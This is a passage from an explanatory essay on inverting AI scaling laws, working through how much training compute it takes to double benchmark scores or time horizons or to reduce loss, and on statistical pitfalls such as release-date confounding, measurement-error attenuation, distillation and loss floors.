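This is much smaller than the multipliers for benchmark scores, but the author qualifies the result with "kind of" in the title. The author points out that Qwen2 72B used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon. The newer model was built with better methods, and the fit doesn't separate their effect from that of compute. A developer who increased compute by 2.7 times and changed nothing else would probably get less than a doubling.

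The fit is also loose. Compute accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, and the author was surprised to find that release date correlates with it better. A second fit, to only four GPT models, looks much closer and gives an exponent of 0.509, but any four points that rise together can appear to fit well. With that exponent, doubling the task length takes 3.9 times the compute.

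The choice between 2.7 and 3.9 matters little for one doubling but much more over several. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires roughly 1,600 times the compute with the larger exponent and 23,000 times with the smaller one. The result also depends on how "month" is defined. One reader of the post observed that a 24-hour task takes a person three working days. Using the 730 hours of a calendar month instead of 167 working hours would raise the multiplier at the larger exponent another eightfold.

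METR (2026) also describes a measure in money, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which AI agents and humans achieve equal results. Agents currently do better on smaller budgets and humans on larger ones. METR notes that this break-even point exists only as long as returns to spending diminish faster for agents than for humans. Once that stops being true, the expenditure horizon is undefined, however capable the agents become. METR suggests that agents' returns then be measured like returns on human research spending, for instance as dollars per 1% gain in efficiency.

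### Work done by people with AI

An employer may care less about any of these scores than about how much work its staff get done. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied this in an experiment where over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, such as correcting a report against its sources or analysing a statistical test. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no AI. A task took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus another $15 if experienced peers graded the work 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 7.

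Among participants with a model, a tenfold increase in its training compute lowered the natural logarithm of task time by 0.0608. That is 5.9% less time, or 6.3% more speed. (The paper's summary gives the 6.3% as a reduction in time, apparently confusing the two.) Halving the time means lowering its logarithm by 0.693, which takes 0.693/0.0608 = 11.4 tenfold increases:

M = 10^11.4 ≈ 250 billion.

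This number is too uncertain to plan around. The standard error is 0.0593, almost as large as the estimate, so the data are compatible with compute having no effect. In that case, no amount of compute would halve the time. The compute regression also has no term for release date, so better methods may have contributed to the small estimated effect.

The multiplier is so large partly because the measure is a person's time. The person still has to read the instructions, decide what to ask, check the answer and submit the work, and a larger model may do little to speed up those steps. The participants also had only a basic chat window with limited access to tools, so the model couldn't take over the whole task.

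*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found a stronger effect in an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators. A tenfold increase in compute raised their speed by 12.3% and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. At those rates, doubling speed takes a little under a million times the compute, and doubling earnings per minute takes about 44,000 times. Both experiments measure workers' speed, but the compute multipliers for doubling it differ by a factor of more than 250,000, possibly because translation suits language models better than a manager's work does.

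The answer changes again if performance means the quality of the work. For tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also had the models answer alone. Their average grade rose by 0.51 points on a 0–7 scale with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. When people worked with a model, the grade stayed around 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. A buyer who went by the AI-only grades would expect steady gains from larger models, but the fitted slope for people working with AI is slightly negative, so inverting that fit gives no compute multiplier.

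That null result doesn't rule out a small gain. The slope for people with AI is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with a true gain of up to about a quarter of a point per tenfold increase in compute, but not with one as large as the AI-only slope of 0.51.

The result can even depend on which quantity is averaged. Before any statistical adjustment, people with a model took a mean of 1,499 seconds per task, compared with 1,600 for people without one. That 6% reduction is too small to distinguish from chance. Mean base pay per minute, however, was 50% higher with a model, at $1.47 compared with $0.98. Base pay was a flat $15 per task, so both measures depend only on task time. Very quick workers earn so much per minute that they raise the mean pay rate substantially, but they barely change the mean time. For a company that pays its staff by the hour, mean time is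 the more relevant measure.

Merali also reports that task time fell by about 8% with each year of model progress, and attributes 56% of this to compute. This split is shaky because it comes from subtracting the compute estimate from the yearly trend, and the two cover different groups of people. The yearly trend includes the participants without AI, whom the regression treats as having a model from November 2022, so the trend partly reflects the benefit of having any AI. The compute estimate leaves those participants out.

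### Picking a measure

"Twice as good" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. *General capability* gives the example of temperature: 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, but such ratios are meaningful in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. The essay notes that benchmark scores do have a zero, so 20% is double 10%, but this means twice as many right answers, and nobody knows how that translates into ability.

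Combined indices of capability, like the Celsius scale, have an arbitrary zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models and benchmarks on one scale and estimates that capability at a given level of training compute rose by a median of around 0.4 units a year. An analyst can sensibly ask how much compute a gain of 0.4 units would take, but the compute needed to double a model's score depends on where the scale's zero was set.

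A usable measure has no ceiling within the projected range and tracks what the decision depends on. A developer choosing a model to answer customers without supervision needs the error rate on a single attempt, which is nearly equivalent to using the odds of success when scores are close to the maximum. Someone planning to delegate whole projects to AI should use the time horizon at an acceptable success rate. For an employer whose staff will keep doing the work with AI's help, the best available measure is probably minutes per task at a given quality, although its multiplier is the least certain.

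The statement should also include the starting level. The multiplier depends directly on that level when the gain is measured in percentage points or log-odds. A pure power law would make the level irrelevant, but even then the slope may differ between small and large models. "From 45% to 90% on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, about 1,080 times the compute at 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase" gives another analyst enough detail to check the estimate or redo it with a different slope.

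## Estimating the exponent from data on models

The exponent for a benchmark score or a time horizon usually comes from a regression across published models. The regression is simple, and much of the disagreement between published exponents comes from earlier choices about which models to include, how to treat their release dates and what to count as their compute.

### Fitting the line

The table lists six invented models, two from each of three years. Compute is in arbitrary units, and the score has no upper limit.

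| Year | Compute | Score | log₁₀ compute (x) | log₁₀ score (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 20.0 | 0 | 1.301 |
| 2022 | 10 | 25.2 | 1 | 1.401 |
| 2023 | 10 | 28.3 | 1 | 1.451 |
| 2023 | 100 | 35.6 | 2 | 1.551 |
| 2024 | 100 | 39.9 | 2 | 1.601 |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 50.2 | 3 | 1.701 |

To fit a power law, first take logarithms, as in the last two columns. Then subtract each column's mean, 1.5 for x and 1.501 for y. For each model, multiply the two differences together, and add up the six products, which gives 0.75. Finally, divide by the sum of the squared differences in x, which is 5.5:

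b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 0.75 / 5.5 = 0.136.

The exponent, 0.136, is the slope of the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. With this exponent, doubling the score takes 2^(1/0.136), or about 160, times as much compute.

### Better methods counted as compute

That answer is far too low for a developer who only adds compute. Within any one year, ten times the compute multiplies the score by 1.26, so the exponent with methods held fixed is 0.1, and doubling the score takes 1,024 times the compute. Better methods account for the remaining gains, raising every score by 12% a year. Later models also tend to be larger, so a fit that leaves out dates attributes part of this improvement to compute.

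Each year adds 0.05 to the log score, and models with ten times the compute are released 0.727 years later on average. The slope is therefore too steep by 0.05 × 0.727 = 0.036.

Adding the release year to the regression removes the error, because the slope then depends only on differences between models of the same year. This works here because every year has a smaller and a larger model. If the data held only the largest model from each year, compute and date would always rise together, and no regression could separate their effects. The slope would be 0.15, so a doubling would seem to take only about 100 times the compute.

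In *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, adding year effects lowers the full-sample exponent from 0.064 to 0.058. The preprint calls the difference insignificant, but the lower exponent raises the compute multiplier for doubling performance from about 50,000 to 155,000. The preprint does not adjust its frontier exponent of 0.159 for year effects, and gives as its reason that all the models date from 2024 and 2025, although two calendar years are enough to include one year effect.

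### A historical attempt to separate the two

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to separate methods from compute for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula in which one part of the loss shrinks with the number of parameters, N, and another with the number of training tokens, D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β.

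They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so a year of better methods has the same effect as using a slightly larger model trained on slightly more text. They compared around 90 variants by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit, and chose one with α = 0.068 and β = 0.040.

The paper summarises these exponents as loss falling roughly as C^(−1/20), in line with Kaplan and colleagues. This exponent looks about twice as large as it should be. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a hundredfold increase allows roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and the exponent for compute is about half the exponent for either one. With the best split between parameters and data, the compute exponent is αβ/(α + β) = 0.025, so halving the loss would take nearly a trillion times the compute instead of a million. Anyone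 inverting a published exponent should check that it is for compute and not for parameters or data.

The separation was only partly successful. Neither of the two date terms differs significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, a higher date term for parameters came with a lower one for training data, and only their combined effect was reasonably stable. That combined effect implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues warn that larger scale and better methods arrived together, so their contributions are hard to separate.

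The data also couldn't show whether better methods change the exponents or only the constant. Variants in which the exponents changed over time predicted the left-out models about as well as the chosen variant did. Ord thinks better methods change only the constant, and the growth preprint differs from him on this.

### Why a date term may not be enough

A date term assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, so the unobserved quality of those methods may correlate with scale even within one year.

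Suppose in the invented data the developer of each year's larger model also has better methods, which raise its score by 7%. The exponent estimated with year effects is then 0.13 instead of 0.1, and doubling the score seems to take about 200 times the compute. If the smaller model has the 7% advantage instead, the estimated exponent is 0.07 and doubling the score seems to take about 20,000 times the compute.

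A company with a strong data team may have both the largest dataset and the best methods, or a company with much better methods may already be ahead and see no reason to pay for more data. Whitfill notes that experiments with fixed methods give a data exponent of around 0.37, about nine times the 0.04 that Ho and colleagues estimated. This suggests that hidden quality differences lowered their estimate, though Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

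Adding a term for each developer, as Mertens and colleagues do, removes lasting differences between companies but not the large differences between models from the same company. After allowing for developer and period, the model at the 90th percentile in their data turns compute into performance 41 times more efficiently than the one at the 10th.

Another difficulty is that some methods help large models more than small ones. Ho and colleagues calculate that the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 finding that developers should train on more text per parameter, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for Google's much larger PaLM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two such changes, the Chinchilla rule and the switch from an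 older design to transformers.

Methods like these change the exponent as well as the constant. If a new method doesn't change the score at a compute of 10 but raises it by 12% at 1,000, the exponent between those points rises from 0.100 to 0.125. Doubling the score then takes 256 times the compute instead of 1,024. So the growth preprint could be right that better methods steepen the slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a model in which methods only multiply compute by a constant is misspecified for the same reason. It adds that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing.

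If so, the exponent depends on which methods are held fixed, and a developer planning a run needs the exponent for the methods it will use.

### Noise in the compute figures

The biases so far can run in either direction, but random error in compute estimates pulls the exponent towards zero. If an analyst overestimates a model's compute, its point lands too far to the right, where its score looks poor. An underestimate moves it to the left, where its score looks good. Both flatten the line. If the errors are unrelated to true compute and to performance, then in a large sample

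fitted b = true b × S² / (S² + s²),

where S is the standard deviation of true log₁₀ compute across the models and s is the standard deviation of the errors. Statisticians call this attenuation. Random noise in the log scores makes the exponent less certain but doesn't bias it.

Epoch AI's confidence bands give a realistic value for s. A 90% range of a factor of 3 either way is ±0.477 on the log₁₀ scale. If the errors are normally distributed, dividing 0.477 by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.29. The table applies the formula to a true exponent of 0.1 with S = 1, which means that the middle 90% of models span about a 2,000-fold range of compute. This is not far from the 1,321-fold range in Mertens and colleagues' data.

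| 90% range of each estimate | s | Fitted exponent | Compute for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.100 | 1,024 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | 0.092 | 1,800 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | 0.073 | 13,000 |
| Within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | 0.055 | 305,000 |

Even compute estimates accurate to within a factor of 10, which Epoch AI labels "likely", make the gain appear to need 13 times as much compute as it does. An analyst who knows s, the standard deviation of the errors in log compute, can correct the fitted exponent by dividing it by S²/(S² + s²), where S is the standard deviation of true log compute, but few published regressions include this correction.

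Undisclosed training compute for recent closed models makes attenuation worse. Epoch AI's table of GPQA Diamond scores has no training compute for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Leaving such models out removes many of the largest and reduces S. With S = 0.5 and errors within a factor of 10, the fitted exponent is 0.040 and the apparent multiplier is about 29 million. Including them with rough guesses of their compute increases s. A third option is to infer their compute from their scores, but then the errors are no longer random and the fit becomes partly circular. The growth preprint describes its compute data as including figures inferred from performance.

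It also argues that frontier models have better documentation, which might explain their higher exponent. But many leading closed models have worse documentation. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 has a 90% range from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP and, according to a note, is based on much less information than most others.

Correcting for dates can also make attenuation worse, because year effects remove the real differences in compute between years but not the errors in the compute figures. If each figure in the invented data were only accurate to within a factor of 10, a regression without dates would give an exponent of 0.097 on average, close to the true 0.1, because the two biases happen to cancel. Adding year effects would lower it to 0.040. So when the preprint's exponent falls from 0.064 to 0.058 with year effects, the cause could be algorithmic progress, attenuation or both.

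### Which models to include

A line fitted to all models shows what a typical developer achieves, and the data include many developers who use their compute poorly. Someone planning a run at a leading laboratory may care more about the best result that a given amount of compute allows. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes this approach, estimating the score a developer can realistically attain after post-training (the further training that follows the main run).

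Using only the best model at each level of compute doesn't remove the need for dates. In the invented data, these four models are also the newest at their levels, and a line through them has a slope of 0.135, almost the same as the uncorrected 0.136.

Keeping only models above a certain score flattens the fitted line, because small models then enter the sample only if they are unusually good for their size. The growth preprint cites such selection as one reason for its steeper frontier slope, but this selection would more likely make the slope shallower.

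A narrow range of compute makes it hard to distinguish exponents, even without measurement error. About 80% of Ho and colleagues' models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws have similar slopes within roughly that range but diverge strongly outside it. Ho and colleagues suspect this is why their exponents are so far from those in the Chinchilla experiments.

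The preprint's frontier exponent also depends on which models are included. Using only models from 2025 gives 0.171, and raising the minimum compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP gives 0.147. Doubling performance would take 58 times as much compute with the first exponent and 112 times as much with the second. But the preprint's summary statistics put the smallest frontier model at 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, so raising the minimum should not have excluded any models or changed the exponent.

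Averaging scores across benchmarks can bias the estimated exponent when models take different tests. Suppose a small model scores 80% on an easy test and doesn't take a hard one, while a large model scores 95% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one. The large model is better on the only test they share, but its average is 62.5%, so a regression on the averages would show performance falling as compute increases. If testers give harder tests mainly to larger models, the estimated exponent will be too low.

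The preprint averages each model's scores over 1 to 13 benchmarks. Its fifth-best frontier model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, with an average of 0.760, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 0.737. Differences in which tests each model took could produce this ranking, though the preprint presents it as a sign that small specialised models can rival much larger ones. Using each model's best benchmark score instead of its average raises the full-sample exponent to 0.095 and cuts the compute multiplier for a doubling of performance from about 50,000 to about 1,500. This measure is also flawed, because the best score often reflects the easiest test.

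A better solution is to estimate the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using only models with more than three scores. Two models can be compared even if they share no tests, as long as enough other models link them. Epoch AI uses this approach for its capabilities index and switched to a Bayesian version in November 2026 to better justify its uncertainty estimates.

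### Compute that nobody counted

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). The compute figure for the small model usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash implicitly includes Pro's compute.

Distilled models are mostly small, so they raise the low-compute end of the chart and flatten the fitted line. Suppose the true exponent is 0.1 and a distilled model with 1 unit of counted compute performs as well as an ordinary model with 3. Comparing the distilled model with an ordinary model at 100 units gives an exponent of 0.076, which raises the estimated compute multiplier for doubling performance from 1,024 to about 9,000.

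An estimate should include the compute used to train the teacher if the company is starting from nothing, but not if it already owns the teacher. For a scaling exponent, it's safest to leave distilled models out, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does in its main estimate, although developers don't always disclose distillation.

Compute figures for reasoning models often leave out both their reinforcement learning and the extra tokens they use to answer. The growth preprint counts only pretraining, the main run on text. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 started from the same pretrained model, so this method gives them practically the same compute. Yet DeepSeek-R1 has an average score of 0.811 in the preprint, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 has 0.716. At the frontier exponent of 0.159, that gap corresponds to 2.2 times the compute.

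This bias makes the slope too steep if the reasoning models are mainly the largest ones, and too flat if they are mainly small. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so an analyst can sometimes add part of the missing compute. The analyst usually has to estimate the compute used at answering time from the tokens used in the test. Where neither figure is available, it's better to fit reasoning models separately or exclude them.

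### Controlled families

In a controlled family of models, dates and hidden quality can't bias the slope. The team that trains the family also knows the compute almost exactly, which removes attenuation. Whitfill therefore recommends experiments, or data in which a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods.

Training is expensive, so most such families are small. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), for example, fits loss for small language models trained with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about five million times the top of that range. Most controlled studies also measure loss, so they don't establish how it translates into useful performance. One exception is *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which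 fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute and finds that it scales predictably.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines both kinds of data. It estimates the slope within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by one recipe, then uses the wider set of models to estimate how the constant has changed. The slopes are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 capability units per unit of the natural log of compute. On this scale, GPT-5 at its high setting is 1.05 units above GPT-4. Closing that gap with fixed methods would take about 190 times the compute at the steepest slope and 6,300 times at the flattest.

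Llama 3.1 has the flattest slope. Distilling the smaller models would produce this effect, but as far as the researchers know, Meta didn't distil them. They are suspicious of the figure but keep it because they have no strong reason to drop it. Even controlled families can therefore give multipliers that differ by a factor of more than 30, so an exponent from one family applies most safely to models trained with the same recipe.

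The same paper relates its capability scale to METR's time horizons. This allows a rough check on the task-length exponent of 0.694, which came from a fit that ignored release dates. Each capability unit adds 3.69 to the natural logarithm of the time horizon. Multiplying this by the average Llama slope of 0.168 gives an exponent of 0.62, so doubling the horizon takes about 3.1 times the compute instead of 2.7. Using the three slopes separately gives between 2.6 and 4.8 times. This calculation assumes that compute lengthens the time horizon in the same way as the other improvements behind the capability scores, which nobody has shown.

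### What to look for before inverting an exponent

A published exponent is ready to invert only if its source reports the following:

- The exact performance measure, including any correction for guessing, and whether the exponent refers to compute, parameters or data.
- The number of models, their release dates, and the lowest and highest compute among them.
- The exponent with and without terms for date and developer, and how closely compute and date rise together.
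- Where the compute figures come from and how large their errors are, with a separate exponent for the well-documented models. None of the figures should come from benchmark scores.
- Which stages of training the compute covers, and how the analyst handled distilled and reasoning models.
- The rule for including models, and whether the line describes the average model or the best at each level of compute.
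- Which benchmarks each model took, and how the analyst combined the scores.
- The standard error, and separate exponents for the smaller and larger models.
- An exponent from at least one family trained by a fixed recipe, on the same measure if possible.

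## Inverting curves that have a floor or change slope

The million-fold multiplier for halving the loss comes from a pure power law, in which loss can fall all the way to zero. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their own data but wrote that it must come eventually. A curve with a floor, E, allows for this flattening:

L = E + A × C^(−b).

Subtracting E from both sides leaves a pure power law for L − E, the part of the loss above the floor. The earlier inversion therefore applies to that part:

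M = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/b).

When the floor E is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula, M = g^(1/b). Otherwise E doesn't cancel, so M depends on both the starting loss and the size of the improvement.

As the target L₂ approaches E, the denominator approaches zero and M grows without limit. Halving the gap between the loss and E always takes 2^(1/b) times the compute, but each halving lowers the loss by less than the one before. No amount of compute reaches a target at or below E on this curve.

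### The Chinchilla law and its re-estimation

The best-known curve with a floor comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of the Chinchilla rule. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and the other two terms are the penalties for limited parameters and limited data.

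To get an exponent for compute, assume that the developer splits a budget of C = 6ND in the best way. At the best split, a one percent increase in N lowers the loss by as much as a one percent increase in D, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. It follows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). This gives the formula used earlier for Ho and colleagues' fit, now as the exponent of the part above the floor:

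b = αβ/(α + β).

These substitutions make the law an exact power law plus a constant, a form that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes has a well-defined inverse. The floor is higher for a developer who can't keep to the best split. For example, with the model fixed at 70 billion parameters, loss under Hoffmann's law can't fall below about 1.78, however much text the developer adds.

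Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the law in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they extracted it from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published parameters fitted these points badly, partly because they had been rounded and partly because the original fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the software had stopped early.

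| | Floor E | α | β | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.178 |

Both laws give a loss of about 2.30 at 10^21 FLOP, which is within the range of the experiments. The next table gives the compute multiplier from that point for several targets, with Kaplan's pure power law (b = 0.050) for comparison.

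| Target loss | Kaplan, no floor | Hoffmann | Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 2.00 | 16 | 82 | 232 |
| 1.90 | 46 | 1,050 | 19,700 |
| 1.80 | 135 | 75,000 | no answer |
| 1.15 (half) | 1,048,576 | no answer | no answer |

For a small improvement, the three curves give nearly the same compute multiplier. For a loss of 1.90, only 17% below the starting loss, the highest multiplier is more than 400 times the lowest. The re-estimated law has a larger exponent than the original, which alone would imply less compute, but its floor is 0.12 higher, so every target in the table requires more compute.

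The Kaplan column is a looser comparison than the other two because Kaplan and colleagues used a different test text and split it into tokens differently. They note that the constants in their laws have no fundamental meaning for this reason. Inverting a pure power law can still work after such a change because the constant cancels, but a floor is specific to the text and its tokens. An analyst therefore can't combine E from one paper with losses from another.

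The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* plots Kaplan's and Hoffmann's curves on one chart, after some adjustment to make them comparable. The curves are close together around 10^20 FLOP. By the post's formulas, Kaplan's curve drops below Hoffmann's floor at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more compute than Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla.

Near the floor, a few data points can greatly change the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs whose models were trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses. Including those runs raises the fitted floor to 1.89 and b to about 0.196. The multiplier then rises from 232 to about 830 for a loss of 2.00, and from 19,700 to well over a hundred million for a loss of 1.90. Leaving the runs out is reasonable, since nobody would train a useful model on so little text. But when a target is within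 a few hundredths of an estimated floor, the inversion is not reliable.

Rounding the fitted values affects the multiplier less than it affects the absolute compute estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. With the rounded values, the law reaches a loss of 2.00 at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 7.8 × 10^22. The multiplier from 2.30 to 2.00 is still 82, because most of the error cancels in the ratio.

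The paper's best-known advice, to increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, has held up better than its estimate of the floor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various perturbations and found that advice robust. But the advice on how to split a compute budget can be good even if the fit poorly predicts what a much larger budget would achieve.

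### Exponents with and without a floor

Hoffmann's exponent of 0.155 describes only the part of the loss above the floor. It would therefore be a mistake to put it into M = g^(1/b) and conclude that halving the total loss takes about 90 times the compute, instead of the million times given by Kaplan's exponent of 0.050. About 88 times the compute (using the unrounded exponent) halves only the part above the floor, which lowers the total loss from 2.30 to 2.00. Another 88 times lowers it to 1.85.

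The two kinds of exponent are related. On a curve with a floor, the elasticity of the total loss is

b × (L − E)/L,

which shrinks as the loss approaches the floor. On Hoffmann's curve it is 0.067 at a loss of 3.00, 0.041 at 2.30 and 0.018 at 1.92, roughly the loss the curve gives for Chinchilla. A straight line fitted to the total loss averages these changing slopes over whatever range the data cover, so it can easily come out near 0.05.

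*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) collects compute exponents from about ten earlier papers. It also fits its own scaling curves to measure the benefit of a better training algorithm. The table shows the most useful of the collected exponents, along with three versions of the paper's own result for AdamW, the standard algorithm.

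| Data | Exponent of total loss, no floor | Exponent of the part above a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | – |
| GPT-3 | 0.048 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.048 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.067 | 0.120 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.154 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, embeddings left out | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, embeddings counted | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, attention counted | 0.045 | 0.069 |

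Ferbach and colleagues fitted the GPT-4 and DeepSeek exponents themselves, using points read off published charts. The exponents in the middle column vary little, and those from the other papers in the collection that fitted no floor also fall between 0.048 and 0.056. Where the same data were fitted both ways, the exponent is larger with a floor, 1.5 times as large in Ferbach's runs and three times as large in Hoffmann's. Ferbach and colleagues list one paper, on model shapes, as including a floor, but its exponent is only 0.052. They took that number from a chart too, and I would check the label before using it.

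The last three rows come from the same training runs with compute counted differently. Embeddings are the parameters that convert tokens into the model's internal numbers and back. They make up a larger share of a small model, so counting them moves the small models furthest to the right on the chart and makes the line steeper. Counting the arithmetic for attention, which relates tokens to one another, has a similar but weaker effect. An exponent should therefore be reported with both the floor and the method used to count compute.

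### When the slope itself changes

Ferbach and colleagues trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text. In their discussion they give exponents of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. They prefer a third curve, with two power laws added together:

L = E + A₁ × C^(−b₁) + A₂ × C^(−b₂).

The first power law has a large exponent, about 0.115, so its contribution shrinks quickly as compute grows. The second, with an exponent of about 0.032, accounts for most of the remaining improvement at large scale. The paper's tables give slightly different exponents for AdamW (0.043 for the fit without a floor, and 0.125 and 0.034 for the two-part fit), and the calculations below use the table values.

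No simple formula inverts a sum of two powers, but a computer can do it by trial and error. It guesses an amount of compute, calculates the loss, raises the guess if the loss is above the target or lowers it if the loss is below, and repeats until the loss matches the target. Doing this for the old and new losses gives two amounts of compute, and M is their ratio.

With C in petaflop-hours (3.6 × 10^18 FLOP), the three fitted curves are:

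- no floor: 3.15 × C^(−0.043)
- one power law and a floor: 0.977 + 2.16 × C^(−0.065)
- two power laws and a floor: 0.105 + 0.402 × C^(−0.125) + 2.63 × C^(−0.034)

At 200 petaflop-hours, about the size of the largest run, all three give a loss of 2.51. From there the multipliers are as follows.

| Target loss | No floor | One power law and a floor | Two power laws and a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 21 | 32 | 29 |
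| 2.0 | 190 | 490 | 370 |
| 1.5 | 156,000 | 15 million | 1.3 million |
| 0.9 | 22 billion | no answer | 11 trillion |

On the fitted two-part curve, the elasticity of total loss falls only from 0.050 at the smallest runs to 0.040 at the largest, so neither the small-scale exponent, 0.115, nor the large-scale one, 0.032, describes the total loss anywhere in the data. For a loss of 2.0, putting 0.032 into M = g^(1/b) gives about 1,200 times the compute, which is three times the correct amount because the faster power law still contributes to the loss. Using 0.115 gives 7 times, which is far too little.

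It is also risky to read the fitted floor E as a fact about language, because the same runs give a floor of 0.98 or 0.105, depending on whether the formula has one power law or two. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted one power law with only an upper limit on the floor, the exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 (with embeddings counted).

### Telling the shapes apart

A missing floor is easiest to spot in the residuals, which are the measured losses minus the fitted ones. If the data have a floor and the analyst fits a pure power law, the measured points tend to lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. Ferbach and colleagues' fits without a floor show this at the small end, where the measured losses are consistently higher than the fitted ones.

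Another way to estimate the floor is to subtract a trial value and plot what remains on log-log axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that subtracting the true floor leaves a straight line. The curve flattens to the right if the trial value is too low and drops steeply if it is too high.

A harder test is to fit each shape to the smaller runs and see which best predicts the largest ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) did this with Hoffmann's data. The Chinchilla formula described the full dataset well, but when fitted only to smaller runs, it predicted larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of their best runs and found that small models led to different projections from large ones.

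Sometimes these tests give a clear answer. OpenAI used a curve with a floor to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. In Ferbach and colleagues' reading of the published chart, a pure power law explains 96% of the variation and a curve with a floor explains 99.99%. But the chart's points span about ten orders of magnitude of compute, and few other datasets cover nearly as wide a range.

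On Ferbach's own runs, which span about four orders of magnitude of compute, the comparison depends on whether the compute count includes embeddings. Without embeddings, one power law plus a floor explains 99.98% of the variation, and so do two power laws plus a floor. With embeddings, one power law plus a floor explains 99.7% and two plus a floor explain over 99.99%, so the bend in the curve looks real. Larger runs would help distinguish the fits, but only slowly. For a run 370 times larger than the biggest, the predicted loss is 1.94 without a floor, 2.02 with one power law and a floor, and 2.00 with two power laws and a floor. Measuring the loss to within 0.02 is easy enough, but a slightly mistuned run could hide the difference between the last two.

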